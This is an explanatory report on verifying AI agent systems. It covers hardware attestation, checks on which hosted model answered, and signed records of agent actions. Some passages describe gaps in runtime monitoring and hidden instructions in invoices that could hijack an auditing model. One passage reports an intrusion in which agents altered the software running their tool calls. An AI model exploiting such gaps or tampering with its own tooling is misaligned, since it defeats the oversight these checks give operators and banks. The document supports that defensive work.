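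A GPU report recorded yesterday, or made for somebody else's connection, would contain the wrong *g* and fail. The nonce alone doesn't prove that the eight GPUs are in this machine, because software could send *g* to a GPU somewhere else. So the bank also relies on the measured software in the VM to request reports from the GPUs the VM uses.

Including *K* guards against a relay attack, in which an attacker shows the bank genuine reports from a good machine while reading the bank's traffic on another. It can also cause a problem for the many websites that put a load balancer or web firewall in front of their machines. If that device decrypts the traffic, the bank sees the device's key instead of *K*. Spina and colleagues believe this affects most real deployments. The operator can use a load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it, or set up a second encrypted channel inside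 the first. Working versions of the second channel exist, but nobody has standardised one.

The AMD evidence can be silicon-rooted if the VM can fetch the raw report and AMD's certificates without going through a cloud service. According to MITRE, a silicon-rooted path for GPUs is on vendors' roadmaps, but no managed cloud service offers one yet. The GPU evidence therefore goes through NVIDIA's attestation service, and the bank has to trust AMD as a manufacturer and NVIDIA as both a manufacturer and a service operator.

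A Provider-Independent bank would have to treat the GPU evidence as "not applicable", which doesn't prevent an overall pass under the verdict rules. The bank, despite taking the most suspicious stance, could therefore receive a pass for a machine whose GPUs nobody it trusts has checked. The draft doesn't specify what should happen if the machine's own baseline requires GPU attestation. It also describes each machine's verdict as single and authoritative, yet allows different stances to lead to different verdicts. The next revision should settle both points. Until then, the bank would do better to accept NVIDIA's service openly, as a Provider-Limited party, or to refuse the machine.

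If one of the eight GPUs fails attestation, the whole machine fails. This makes sense when a large model is spread over all eight, because the GPUs pass intermediate results to one another throughout the calculation. A single compromised GPU could read part of the invoice or alter the payment instruction, even if the other seven were sound. The publisher has to report the number of GPUs and a verdict for each, so the operator can tell which one to replace.

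The rule is burdensome to follow. One outdated driver can take eight expensive chips out of service, and renewing every GPU report each minute would produce 11,520 reports a day for the machine. Spina and colleagues leave each operator to manage this burden. Their guidance on GPUs is only informative so far, but they intend to make it binding after hearing from vendors.

### One vocabulary for the results

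After these checks, the bank wants a short answer in the same terms whichever chip produced the evidence. Two IETF drafts are meant to provide it. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the vocabulary. A verifier can score a machine on its configuration, loaded programs, file system, hardware and individual identity, and on whether outsiders can see into its memory, how it encrypts stored data and where its incoming data comes from. Each score is a whole number that falls into one of four tiers.

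| Tier | Standard scores | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 1 (−1 if the verifier malfunctioned) | The verifier makes no claim |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier supports this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

Other negative numbers are for reasons that aren't in the standard list. In the 2023 version of the draft, Voit and colleagues gave genuine hardware a score of 2, and genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities a score of 32. An AMD report and an Arm token have different formats, but a verifier that can process both can give each a hardware score of 2.

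*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines the token that carries the scores, called an EAR. It is a kind of EAT that names the verifier, gives a separate result for each component and can identify the policies applied. If the token has an overall status, it can be no better than the worst component's. For the machine with eight GPUs, one contraindicated GPU would make the whole machine contraindicated, which matches MITRE's rule. MITRE still uses its own labels of pass, alert and fail, and plans to align them with AR4SI later.

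The overall status can be misleading on its own. In one of the draft's examples, an Arm machine receives "affirming" for both its platform and its realm, although the verifier scored only the realm's identity and made no claim about the software inside. The verifier for an Arm platform may have no record of what a customer's software should look like, so the relying party has to finish the appraisal. A bank that read only the status would wrongly conclude that the invoice agent had been checked.

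An EAR can also include the original evidence, so that an auditor or a second verifier can repeat the appraisal. Including the evidence is optional because it may be private. This option would be of limited use with MITRE's split verifier, which is designed to keep most of the raw evidence inside the machine.

Fossati and colleagues use the open-source verifier Veraison in their examples. Veraison takes evidence, evaluates it under a stated policy and issues the result as an EAR. It can also pass on a verified public key, which the bank could use to recognise the machine. A bank could run Veraison on its own computers and read the code to see how it produces its scores. The bank would still have to obtain the reference values and write a policy.

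Neither draft is a standard yet. Voit and colleagues published version 10 of AR4SI on 18 May 2026, after version 09 had expired, and version 10 will expire on 19 November 2026 unless they renew it. Version 04 of EAR also dates from May and expires on 27 November. An IETF working group took up EAR in April 2025, according to the document history of the IETF's *EAT Attestation Results* (2025), and programmers have already implemented it in C, Go and Rust. The EAR draft still contains slips, such as an explanation of one example that includes a configuration warning missing from the token.

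### Controls for AI models, and what they miss

In MITRE's framework, Spina and colleagues fit the AI controls into the image and runtime layers rather than adding a separate layer for AI. The most important of these controls concern the model's weights. A weights file can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing it at every start would take too long. Instead, the operator stores the weights under authenticated encryption, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the file.

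Spina and colleagues consider this equivalent to hashing. It detects tampering equally well, but it is worse at identifying the model. Two companies that encrypt the same weights with different keys get different files, so the bank couldn't check its encrypted file against a hash published by the model's developer. The bank would need another of the framework's controls, the developer's signature over a list of the model's files.

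The framework also measures the system prompt and the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The operator can sign a list of approved data sources, and the runtime layer flags connections to any others. This might stop the invoice agent from looking up account numbers on a fraudster's website, but it wouldn't stop a false invoice that arrived in the approved mailbox. For gradual changes in a model's behaviour, the draft provides only a connection point for outside monitoring tools and doesn't yet define what evidence they should supply.

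The draft excludes prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take over an agent, from its scope. According to the draft, the runtime layer can miss an attacker who keeps to normal patterns of activity, as well as data smuggled out through a permitted connection. The layer's basic kernel checks don't detect some ways of redirecting kernel functions, and an operator whose tools have this gap must disclose it. The draft leaves attestation between agents to future work.

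AI software is often written in Python, which can load or generate code while it runs, and measurements of program files may also miss that code. This gap matters especially for agents. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents altered the software that carried out their tool calls. The runtime layer might have caught this if they had launched an unapproved program, but not necessarily if they had changed code inside one already running.

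Even with every layer switched on, the monitoring tools can't tell paying a fraudster from paying a timber yard.

### Where trust in the hardware ends

Attestation depends on the chips keeping their signing keys secret. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened the hardware guarantees of several chip makers. The chip makers say these products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access to a machine.

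MITRE likewise assumes that the chips work as specified and that nobody has stolen their signing keys, and it relies on the cloud company's security guards and locked doors to prevent physical attacks. An attacker who extracted a key from one genuine chip could sign a valid-looking report about software that the machine never loaded, and MITRE concedes that the framework couldn't detect such forged measurements.

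This also limits the Provider-Independent stance. It removes the cloud company from the chain of signatures, but the machine is still in that company's building, so the bank still relies on the company to prevent tampering.

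## Checking which model answered when many providers host it

The machine with eight GPUs ran its own copy of the model. Many agents instead send their prompts to a model on another company's servers, so even a sound attestation of the agent's own machine does not show which model answered. The problem is most visible with *open-weight* models, whose trained weights anyone can download, because many companies offer the same model under the same name. A host can substitute a smaller model or compress the weights to save money, or run the right model badly by accident.

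### The K2 Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI develops the open-weight model Kimi K2 and also sells access to it. The model performed inconsistently across hosts, and customers had no easy way to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The company released an open-source test that focuses on tool calls, the part of a model's output that an agent acts on.

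The test sends a host a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of tools the model may use, and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. The full set has 4,000 requests. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for a testing toolkit that includes a version of the test, describes the 2,000 that are published and two main measures. *Schema accuracy* is the share of tool calls whose arguments fit the tool's declared format. *Trigger similarity* measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's. If *P* is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and *R* is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host matched, the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a host needs roughly 0.73 to pass.

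An earlier version of the test reduced each host's counts to one similarity score. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an automated summary of the project, lists 99.26% for Moonshot's own faster service, 92.87% for NovitaAI, 70.49% for Nebius and just under 50% for Chutes and AtlasCloud. These figures are for one version of the model and may have changed since. The score measures the distance between two sets of totals, so a score of 49% doesn't mean that half the replies were wrong.

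A run described in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is more informative, because the tester knew which model was running. vLLM is open-source software for serving models, and an engineer used it to run Moonshot's published weights. Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls, and vLLM produced 218. He traced the shortfall to three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
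- It converted empty messages into a form that the model's *chat template*, the rules for laying out a prompt, couldn't handle.
- Its parser threw away whole tool calls if their identifiers departed slightly from Moonshot's format.

After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325. Trigger similarity was 0.84, which would clear the 0.73 threshold even though nearly a quarter of the calls still failed the format check. Some of the failures were calls to tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, and vLLM had no equivalent. The verifier therefore compares whole services, and Moonshot's includes software that doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

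A "valid" call is also only a well-formed one, and it could still pay the fraudster.

Moonshot released a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model in 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from hosts using the wrong sampling settings. The new test therefore first checks that a host enforces the right ones. It then runs image tasks, long mathematics problems (which expose compression), tool calls and a coding test that Moonshot has not made public. The full test took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also lets hosts test their systems before a model's release and plans to publish a table of results.

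Other developers have built similar tools. MiniMax publishes a verifier for its M2 model, which EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* extends to M2.5 and M2.7, and OpenAI offers a script for hosts of its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, re-scores them about every five minutes on speed, tool-call records and benchmarks (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). These tools are useful for choosing a host but weaker as evidence in a dispute, because each developer grades hosts against its own service, and Moonshot competes for customers with the hosts it grades.

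### Ten malformed calls against sixty

Suppose Moonshot's service and another host each make 2,000 tool calls. Moonshot's returns 10 malformed calls, a rate of 0.5%, and the other host's returns 60, or 3%. If both had the same underlying error rate, the best estimate of it would be 70 out of 4,000, or 0.0175. The standard error of the difference between the two rates would then be

√(0.0175 × 0.9825 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.0041.

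The difference is 0.025, or about six standard errors. If the calls fail independently, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. But if they came from 200 conversations of ten calls each, and the ten calls in each conversation always succeeded or failed together, the sample would effectively contain only 200 observations. The standard error would then be about three times as large and the gap only 1.9 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence.

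Even a solid gap isn't enough to identify the cause. A smaller model might omit required fields in 3% of its calls. The correct model might do the same after the host compressed its weights to 4 bits each. Or the correct, uncompressed model might write perfect calls that a faulty parser then damages. The result is 60 in all three cases. The engineer at vLLM could tell these causes apart because he controlled the server. When he built the prompt by hand and sent it to a lower-level interface, which a customer usually can't do, most of the failures disappeared.

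A small gap is also weak evidence that a host is running the right model, because a host with something like the Enforcer could bring its malformed calls close to zero while serving the wrong model.

Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity. In August 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduced a chart of gpt-oss-120B's results on a mathematics competition. Eight hosts had a median of 93.3%, Google Vertex had 83.3% and Amazon had 80.0%. Two of the eight, Groq and Azure, had scored lower shortly before. One would expect a corrected setting to produce quick recoveries like these, but the scores alone can't rule out a change of model.

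### Why the same weights give different answers

In *Provider Variance*, written for OpenRouter, Clark (2025) observes that the same weights at the same precision should in theory give the same results. In practice they often don't, even on one company's machines.

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks a token. Computing the logits takes billions of additions, and computers round after each one, so the order of the additions can change the result. With numbers kept to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different GPUs, and different software on the same GPU, add in different orders.

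The order of the additions can also change from minute to minute. A server processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the server splits up the additions. In models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, other customers' requests can also affect which sub-networks a token uses. If two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

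Thinking Machines, an AI company, measured the effect in 2025. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company ran one prompt through the same software 1,000 times with the model Qwen-3-235B and got 80 different outputs, despite always taking the top-scoring token to avoid deliberate randomness. Thinking Machines also showed that much of the variation disappears on fixed hardware if the GPU programs add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. That would help a single host, but it doesn't help two hosts with different chips match each other.

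Precision and sampling cause larger differences. Many hosts store weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but changes the logits slightly. Hosts also choose a *temperature*, which sets how often the sampler picks less likely tokens, and they may exclude unlikely tokens or penalise repetition. Some add hidden system prompts. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a scan of 75 OpenRouter endpoints (each a single host's offering of a single model), 44% departed from the model's official chat template.

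Faults can come from the developer too. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of faults in its own service. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that systematically kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters and wrote code with obvious syntax errors. A hash of the weights would not have detected the fault, because the weights had not changed.

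### Statistical tests from outside

A checker with no access to a host's systems can send it prompts and compare the replies with those from a trusted copy of the model. Model Equality Testing (MET), by Gao and colleagues, compares the two sets of replies character by character. Wang and colleagues report that MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks each of the host's replies among about 100 that the checker has generated with the trusted copy.

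The main problem is false positives. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system message, using a single space, a short sentence or a 50-token customer-service prompt. MET wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 trials, and the rank-based test did so in 8. The single space alone caused MET to make this error for three of the five models. Some of the 11 flagged Llama endpoints may therefore have been running the right weights with a different system message.

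Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, ignores the wording and looks at which tools a model prefers.

1. The checker writes 20 requests, each of which several equivalent tools could fulfil, such as three calendar programs.
2. It sends each request 50 times to the host and 50 times to the trusted copy, shuffling the order of the tools.
3. It works out how often each tool was chosen and adds up the squared differences between the two sets of shares.
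4. It randomly reassigns the "host" and "trusted" labels 1,000 times and recalculates the total. If the real total is higher than 95% of these, it rejects the host's claim.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and gave one false alarm in the 15 trials with altered system messages. An audit takes 1,000 queries and costs less than a dollar. But a host can evade the test by mixing models. The test missed a host that served GPT-5.4 for 40% of requests and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini for the rest. A host that can use the cheaper model for 60% of requests still has a good reason to cheat, although Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve the real model so often limits the benefit.

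*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for partial substitution. The checker runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each returned reply is. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the local model gives it. The checker subtracts the model's expected surprise at each token, adds up the differences over the reply and divides by their standard deviation to get a score *z*. It then finds the single temperature at which the *z* scores balance out across the batch. This corrects for most legitimate differences in settings, which shift all the replies together, but a substitute model still leaves a few replies with unusually high scores. The checker counts the replies with *z* above 3 and compares the count with a limit set using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

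On 26 endpoints that looked honest from their documentation and a short probe, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. MET and the rank-based test, calibrated for the same range of honest settings, detected none in the short-reply trials. API-TAIL required less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on one GPU. But it also detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform. Doubling the number of requests didn't help. The 26 endpoints also exclude those known to compress weights to 4 bits, inject their own prompts or ignore the requested temperature, which are the hosts most likely to trigger a false alarm.

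AgentProv also has a weakness in its reference settings. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that AgentProv compares the host with the claimed model in only one configuration, so an honest change of system prompt or sampling settings may alter the tool choices. An outside test can give the bank a reason to ask questions, but it can't show which model wrote a particular payment instruction.

### Re-computation with a tolerance

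If the checker has the weights, it can run the host's reply back through the model. Rounding rules out an exact match, so the checker needs a tolerance. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) applies its tolerance to the model's internal activations.

1. While generating a reply, the host looks at the output of the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens and keeps the 128 largest values with their positions. Large values suffer least from rounding.
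2. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing the layer's full output for 32 tokens of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 262 kilobytes.
3. The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model and extracts the same values.
4. It compares the two sets. With 16-bit numbers it allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), and sets limits on the average difference in the remaining digits.

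In tests by Ong and colleagues, this method caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm, across several types of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that a single threshold for all models missed smaller changes such as compression, though they could detect 4-bit weights from the same values after tuning the threshold to each model.

Checking a reply is faster than generating it, because the checker can process the whole reply at once instead of token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' computers, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster. Karvonen and colleagues say a speedup of three to five times is common. The checker can also test only a random sample of replies. If a host uses a different model for 10% of its replies, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

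TOPLOC doesn't show that the claimed model generated the text. A host could have a cheaper model write the payment instruction, then run the claimed model over it once to produce matching values. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this requires the computation the host wanted to avoid, but a single pass takes several times less computation than generation, so the host would still save some.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking the sampling as well. The host and the checker agree on a random *seed*, a number from which both derive the same "random" noise. For each token *i* with logit *ℓᵢ*, noise *gᵢ* and temperature *T*, the sampler computes

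*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

and picks the token with the highest *z*. The checker repeats the calculation and notes how far the host's token falls short of its own top choice. Suppose the checker's top two tokens score 7.31 and 7.29. If the host chose the runner-up, the shortfall is 0.02, and rounding explains it. A token that scores 4.10 has a shortfall of 3.21, which is suspicious. The checker averages the shortfalls over many tokens.

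With honest hosts, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit from 16-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect compression of the model's working memory. When Karvonen and colleagues widened the tolerance to cover several kinds of GPU, the method could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one of the three models. A 50-token payment instruction would usually be too short for Token-DiFR to check. A variant, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values much as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens but, like TOPLOC, can't check how tokens were sampled.

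Token-DiFR needs no change to vLLM, but the host must accept a seed and disclose its sampling method. Otherwise, a checker can request replies at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, but a dishonest host could recognise those requests and behave well only for them. Karvonen and colleagues did not test *speculative decoding*, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them.

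### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the secrets behind it. To prove which model answered, the host first publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a short value that hides the weights but prevents the host from substituting others later. The host then runs the model on the prompt and generates a proof that the committed weights produced the output. The checker needs only the commitment, the prompt, the output and the proof, and doesn't have to set a tolerance because the proof covers exact integer arithmetic. A dishonest host has practically no chance of forging the proof.

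The obstacle is how long proving takes. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through it. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days. Karvonen and colleagues, like Ong and colleagues, add another 23 days by counting the commitment again for every token. That seems too harsh, since a host could reuse a commitment to the same weights. A 2025 system, zkTorch, needed about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 50-token payment instruction would take a day and a half to prove.

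Most such systems also require the host to rewrite the model as an *arithmetic circuit*, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. Ong and colleagues warn that this reduces the model's quality and rules out fast serving software such as vLLM. The proof may therefore cover a slightly different model from the one customers normally use.

### Measuring the weights in a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides signed evidence about the weights file rather than the calculation. This evidence includes a hash of the weights, which a verifier compares with the published hash. The verifier needs the published hash and the chip maker's trust anchor, but not the weights. The TEE must also sign the reply, or the host could attest one machine and answer from another.

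There are no error rates comparable with those for TOPLOC or API-TAIL, and Sokolov's emulated test used only a stand-in for the model. Any change to the weights also changes the hash completely, even when an honest host converts them to 8 bits, so someone has to publish a reference hash for every permitted version. Checking the hash would have caught Anthropic's fault and the vLLM faults only if the measurements also covered the software around the weights and the verifier knew which versions were defective.

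Sokolov notes that if the host sampled at random, nobody can re-run the model later and expect the same output. To reproduce it, an investigator would also need the same numerical software and evidence that records the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator.

| Method | What the checker must hold | Errors found | Cost found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test | A trusted copy of the model or access to one | API-TAIL: up to 6.9% false alarms; misses some substitutes entirely | Under $1 per audit | Can't vouch for a single reply |
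| Re-computation | The weights, the prompt and the reply, plus a seed for Token-DiFR | Near-perfect on 4-bit weights; weaker on small changes | One pass through the model per reply checked | Useless without the weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof | Practically no false proofs, by design | 13 to 44 minutes of proving per token | Far too slow |
| TEE measurement | A reference hash and a trust anchor | No rates published | No figures published | Trusts the chip; the hash covers only the file |

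For an open-weight model, the best approach at present is probably to combine a TEE measurement on every reply with re-computation of a random few. The measurement identifies the model file, and the re-computation detects software that mishandles it.

### When only the developer holds the weights

Outsiders can't use re-computation if the developer keeps its weights secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their leading models. API-TAIL fails for the same reason. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) starts from the position of an ordinary customer, who sees only a fixed interface and doesn't control the sampling or the logs. It proposes checking a model's identity using the summaries of its reasoning that some services display.

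Resellers are easier to check because the developer's own service can act as the trusted copy. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter with the same models bought from OpenAI, and found no significant difference in any of them. But they also cite a survey of other resellers in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check, including one that sold the small open model GLM-4-9B as GPT-5.

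But this doesn't verify the developer's own service. A customer could repeat the test each month to find out whether the model behind a name had changed, but the test wouldn't show which model it was originally.

If a developer publishes the hash of a secret file, and a TEE confirms that a machine loaded a file with that hash, the bank knows only that the two files are the same. It doesn't know whether the file is the model the developer advertised, or the one that passed the developer's safety tests. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limitation, since it ties the reply to committed weights that nobody outside has seen. A transparency log would stop the developer from giving different customers different hashes, but they could all be getting the same misleading one.

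An independent laboratory could make the hash informative by testing the file behind it. The laboratory would run its tests inside a TEE that measures the weights, so it would never have to receive them, and would then sign a statement linking the hash to the results. If that hash matched the one in the invoice agent's evidence, the bank would know that the model answering its customer was the one the laboratory had tested. The bank would still have to trust the laboratory's choice of tests.

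Cloud companies might also be able to confirm which model answered. AWS holds the copies of other companies' models that it runs on Bedrock, so it may be able to hash the files it serves. But AWS sells those models, so it would be vouching for its own service. When a developer runs its model only on its own machines, no cloud company can provide even this partial check. Without an agreed right of inspection, an outsider can then get at most the developer's word, backed by a chip maker's signature.

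### What a common standard would have to fix

A model name is too vague to test against. The K2 faults disappeared partly because Moonshot changed the chat template in the published download but not the weights, so two hosts could both truthfully claim to run "Kimi K2" and behave very differently. A standard identifier would need to include separate hashes for the weights, the chat template and the tokenizer. The model field in a runtime record such as TRACE's is only as precise as the identifier it contains.

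The standard would also have to specify the precision of the weights and working memory, and which conversions may keep the model's original name. Developers could publish a list of approved versions, each with its own hash. This would be fairer than treating all compression as fraud, because a host could honestly serve a 4-bit version by labelling it as one.

For sampling, hosts would have to declare the temperature, the cut-offs for unlikely tokens, any repetition penalties and whether they add a system prompt. Moonshot enforces a temperature of 1.0 for its reasoning models, but practices differ even among developers. *API-TAIL* mentions a developer whose own service applies a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens already used. That service passed the test only because the test's range of honest settings included such penalties. Karvonen and colleagues want hosts to adopt a common sampling algorithm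 and accept a seed with each request. Sampling takes little of the computing time, so this is one of the least burdensome changes a standard could demand.

Hosts can also format replies differently. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* notes that they have no agreed name for the field that contains a model's reasoning. Some use "reasoning" and others use "reasoning_content". An agent that reads the wrong field loses the reasoning from its next prompt and may perform worse, and a tester could mistake the worse performance for a sign of a weaker model.

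Tolerances will be the hardest to agree on, because they determine which providers count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues found that one widely used serving program, running the correct weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B, differed from vLLM about as much as a setup with deliberately compressed working memory did. They left it out of their main baseline because including it would have hidden real compression. A company whose product fell outside the limit would no doubt object. A neutral body would therefore have to set the limits for each model, using results from several kinds of hardware, and publish the data behind them.

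It would also have to limit false alarms over time, not just per test. If a marketplace ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on an honest host every five minutes, the marketplace would accuse that host about 14 times a day.

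## Signed records of agent actions across frameworks

Even if the bank knows which model wrote a payment instruction, it doesn't know what the agent did before and after. The agent may have skipped the purchase order, tried another account first or sent the money twice. To find out, the bank needs an *action record*, a signed, ordered account of the agent's messages, tool calls, authorisations and results. Agent frameworks already keep logs, but each framework uses its own format, and developers designed the logs for debugging rather than settling disputes.

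### What MCP, A2A and OpenTelemetry record

Two open protocols carry much of the traffic that an action record would cover. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. *Agent2Agent* (A2A), which Google developed and gave to the Linux Foundation, lets one agent find another and hand it a task. The invoice agent might read the purchase order through MCP and pass the payment task to a payment agent through A2A.

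*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares the specifications of MCP, A2A and three other protocols against six requirements for agents that make decisions as a group. To meet the audit requirement, a protocol must produce a log that reveals tampering and lets someone reconstruct a decision exactly. The paper rates MCP "partial" because its sessions track the connection and its tool calls return structured replies with metadata, but the specification doesn't define a tamper-evident log or guarantee that anyone can replay what happened. It rates A2A "absent". A2A's optional Traceability extension gives related messages a shared identifier, which helps an engineer follow a task through several systems, but anyone who can edit the logs can also edit the identifiers.

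The difference between the two ratings matters little to the bank, since neither protocol would give it evidence it could check. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that a "partial" rating is a matter of judgement. They rated only what the specifications define, and a company could build a tamper-evident log on top of either protocol. But the bank would then receive a different kind of log from each customer.

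Neither protocol defines when a decision must go to a person. MCP's elicitation feature lets a tool ask the user for input during a task, for example to confirm an amount. A log of the exchange could record that somebody answered "yes" but not whether that person was entitled to approve €4,200.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for collecting data about how software performs. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model, the token count and the tool. Wang (2026) observes in *CAVA* that such conventions make agents' records easier to read. But engineers use this data mainly to find slow or faulty steps, and operators often keep only a sample of it. The conventions also make recording prompts and tool arguments optional, and they don't require anyone to sign the entries.

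### A common format for conversations

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format into which software could translate the logs of different agents. The format is meant to fit the IETF's architectures for attestation and transparency logs, which Birkholz also worked on.

Each record has an identifier, a version number and a session. The session names the model and its provider, and contains an ordered list of entries of five kinds.

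| Entry | What it holds | Example from the invoice payment |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The user's input or the agent's reply | "Pay this month's timber invoices" |
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments | The payment tool, €4,200 and the account number |
| Tool result | The tool's output and, optionally, its status | The bank's reply that it accepted the payment |
| Reasoning | The model's written reasoning, sometimes encrypted | A note that the invoice matches the order |
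| System event | Changes outside the conversation | A higher spending limit for the agent |

The format suits programming better than payments. Optional sections list the files an agent changed and who wrote which lines, although Birkholz and colleagues haven't yet tested the file section on real sessions. The draft relies on a "contributor" field to identify who performed an action, but that field only describes who wrote a piece of code. The format has no dedicated field for the person who approved a payment. A framework could record the approval in a message or a system event, but another might well put it elsewhere.

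A tool call must have a type, a name and arguments. The time and the identifier that links the call to its result are optional, so a valid record could show a payment without showing when the agent made it or whether it succeeded. A bank would need a stricter profile that made these fields required.

The first version, from February 2026, expired on 29 August, and the second followed two days later. Among other corrections, the second version fixed an inconsistency in the first, which described numeric times as seconds since 1970 in one place and as milliseconds in another. If one program had recorded the time of an October 2026 payment in seconds, a program expecting milliseconds would have read it as a date in January 1970.

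The draft is intended to become a standard, but it is still labelled as an individual proposal under the IETF's naming convention, with Birkholz's name in the filename instead of a working group's. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) has the wider aim of letting auditors trace a user's request to the resulting actions across several organisations' systems, even when the agent's permissions change along the way.

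### What the signature covers

The record travels in a signed envelope with two headers. The signature covers the record and the *protected* header, which identifies the signing algorithm and can name the signer. The *unprotected* header summarises the record, including the agent's vendor, the session's start time and optionally a hash of the contents. Somebody could change the vendor's name there without invalidating the signature, so a verifier should check the summary against the signed record before relying on it.

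A valid signature shows who produced the record but doesn't guarantee that the contents are true, as the draft's security section explains. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. This is more modest and more accurate than the promise of "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" in slides for the IETF's 125th meeting. The draft provides an optional field, which the signer fills in, to name the recording tool separately from the agent so that a relying party can decide how far to trust it.

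A signature can't reveal changes made before signing. Birkholz and colleagues require a signature only after the conversation ends or at set checkpoints, so if an agent works all day and signs in the evening, its record can be edited for hours beforehand. The signer also vouches for the times, so it could backdate a payment. Records signed with a stolen key look genuine, and the furniture maker could falsely claim that its key was stolen in order to disown an embarrassing record.

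A transparency log helps date a record. Its operator returns a receipt showing that the record existed by a certain time, and the furniture maker can attach the receipt to the envelope. If the record was logged before the supposed theft, the furniture maker will find it much harder to disown.

The record can also endanger whoever reads it. If a fraudulent invoice contains hidden instructions for an AI model, the record preserves them, and another model may follow them when it audits the record. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require software to sanitise the contents before displaying them or giving them to an agent. This is a practical concern, since the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had a model read most of their transcripts.

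### One payment, two hashes

Suppose the furniture maker's invoice agent and payment agent run in different frameworks, and both log the same payment in the common format.

| Detail | Invoice agent's entry | Payment agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | send_payment | create_transfer |
| Amount | "4200.00", with "EUR" in another field | 420000, in cents |
| Payee's account | Written in groups of four characters | Written without spaces |
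| Time | 2026-10-05T14:03:07Z | 1791208987000 |
| Order of arguments | Amount first | Account first |

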